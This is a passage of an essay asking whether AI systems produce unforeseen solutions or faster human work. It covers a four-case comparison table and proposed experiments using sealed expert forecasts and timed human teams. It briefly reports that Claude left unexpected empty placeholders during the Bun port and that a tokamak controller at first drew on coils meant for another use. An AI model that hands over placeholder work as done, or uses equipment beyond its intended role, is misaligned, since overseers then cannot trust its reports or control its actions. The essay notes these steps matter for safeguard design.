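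The choice of projects also leaves little room for discovery. Every project is one a client wanted and a person could deliver. Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose value becomes clear only later, such as raising a website's search ranking. In that kind of project, the results could show that a strange approach works. Judges who compare an unusual design with a professional's as soon as it arrives may reject it.

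If AI systems worked like people but faster, you would expect them to do best on projects that take people the least time. In the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as human time rose. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and took minutes to finish others that take people hours. This suggests that the systems don't find the same things difficult as people do, so "the same work, but faster" describes them poorly. The result doesn't show that anything they delivered was unforeseen.

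### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four systems.

| | Bun port | Urania | Tokamak controller | Navier–Stokes agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Copying text, then reaching results | None on human designs; improves a calculated score | Reaching results | Copying text, then reaching results |
| **Amount of search** | Small: translate, review and repair | Large | Large, during training | Very large: about 10,000 agents |
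| **Search space** | Rust programs that behave like the old one | Nearly any layout of a detector's parts | Any currents in the coils, at first including coils meant for another use | Any proof, for or against |
| **Check** | Compiler, AI reviewers and existing tests | Calculated sensitivity | Stability of the plasma, then physicists' judgement | Lean |
| **Human-reachable?** | Yes, in about a year | Apparently not in 40 years, though few people were free to search as widely | Perhaps, but engineers would have ruled it out | Probably within a few years |
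| **Prediction** | The old program specified the result | No known prediction of the designs | Many physicists doubted it would work | Tao wrote that a proof looked feasible |
| **Better description** | Faster human work | Unforeseen solutions | Unforeseen solution | Mostly faster human work |

One answer can outweigh the others, so they can't simply be added into a score. The Navier–Stokes agents searched harder than any of the other systems, in an enormous space, and their checker accepted any valid proof. This made a surprise likely, but people had already published a plan and expected it to work. Claude's training would also have allowed surprises in the Bun port, but a million existing checks ruled out most of them in the finished program.

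Tao posted his forecast only hours before OpenAI's announcement, so it shows that he foresaw the result in September 2026, but not that anyone foresaw it ten years earlier. The tokamak entry describes the first controller. The second, which could not use the extra coils, did a job that physicists' own controllers already did, so it is closer to doing human work faster.

The same system can fit different descriptions on different tasks. Anthropic says the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so here the model did human work faster. The company also says the model solved two open problems in black hole physics. To classify those solutions, you would need to know what physicists expected and which methods they were trying.

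A single project can contain both kinds of result. The Bun port produced the program that Sumner wanted, but Claude also created unexpected empty placeholders along the way. The finished program may be enough to judge whether AI can save time on a project, but someone who designs safeguards also needs to look at the steps that led to it.

### Predictions before a run

Hindsight makes many results look obvious, so one useful experiment would collect experts' predictions before an AI system starts. For each of 100 unsolved problems, the experts would write down:

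- the answer they expect
- the methods most likely to succeed, with a probability for each
- the probability that some other method will succeed
- how long a skilled team would need

The organisers would keep the predictions sealed until the run ended. Someone would then have to rewrite all the solutions in the same style, so that the judges couldn't tell which came from the AI system. The judges would then decide whether each successful solution used a listed method.

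The experiment needs human solutions to the same problems for comparison, because experts also fail to predict what other people will do. Suppose the AI system and a group of human teams each solve all 100 problems. If 30 of the system's solutions and 28 of the teams' solutions used unlisted methods, the system was about as predictable as people. If the numbers were 30 and 10, that would be good evidence that the system finds solutions people don't foresee.

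Written forecasts are useful even when they prove roughly right. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with plausible low and high values of 15 and 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original estimate, although it was measured on different tasks. Without the written numbers, people might have remembered only that progress had been faster than she expected.

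Cotra predicted how capable AI systems would become, not how they would solve any particular task. A forecast of methods has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A forecast of "a clever combination of known techniques" would fit almost every proof in mathematics. By contrast, Krenn's belief that two crystals could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement was specific enough for one design to disprove it.

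### More time for people

Another experiment would test whether people could reach the same results given more time. Organisers would give many separate teams problems that an AI system had solved but whose solutions were unpublished. Some teams would have a month and others a year, and none could use the AI system. The organisers would also mix in unsolved problems, because a team that knows a solution exists may try harder to find it.

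Suppose two of 20 teams solve a problem within a month. If every team has the same 10% chance of success each month, about 72% of teams should solve it within a year (1 − 0.9¹²), or about 14 of 20. If about 14 of 20 teams succeed when given a year, the AI system's main advantage on that problem was speed.

If only three of the teams with a year succeed, the extra time has helped very little. The unsuccessful teams may all be making the same mistaken assumption, as Zeilinger thought Krenn's group had done with symmetry, or the three that succeeded may be more skilled. The organisers could test this by telling some of the unsuccessful teams which assumption to drop. If those teams then solved the problem quickly, they had the skill and the assumption had been holding them back.

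Even if all 20 teams failed, that wouldn't prove that people were unable to find the solution. If each team had a 14% chance of success within a year, there would still be about a 5% chance that all of them failed. Twenty teams of four working for a year would also use 80 person-years of labour on a single problem. Problems that take people days or weeks would be a more practical place to start, and organisers could run enough of them to see whether the results varied by field.
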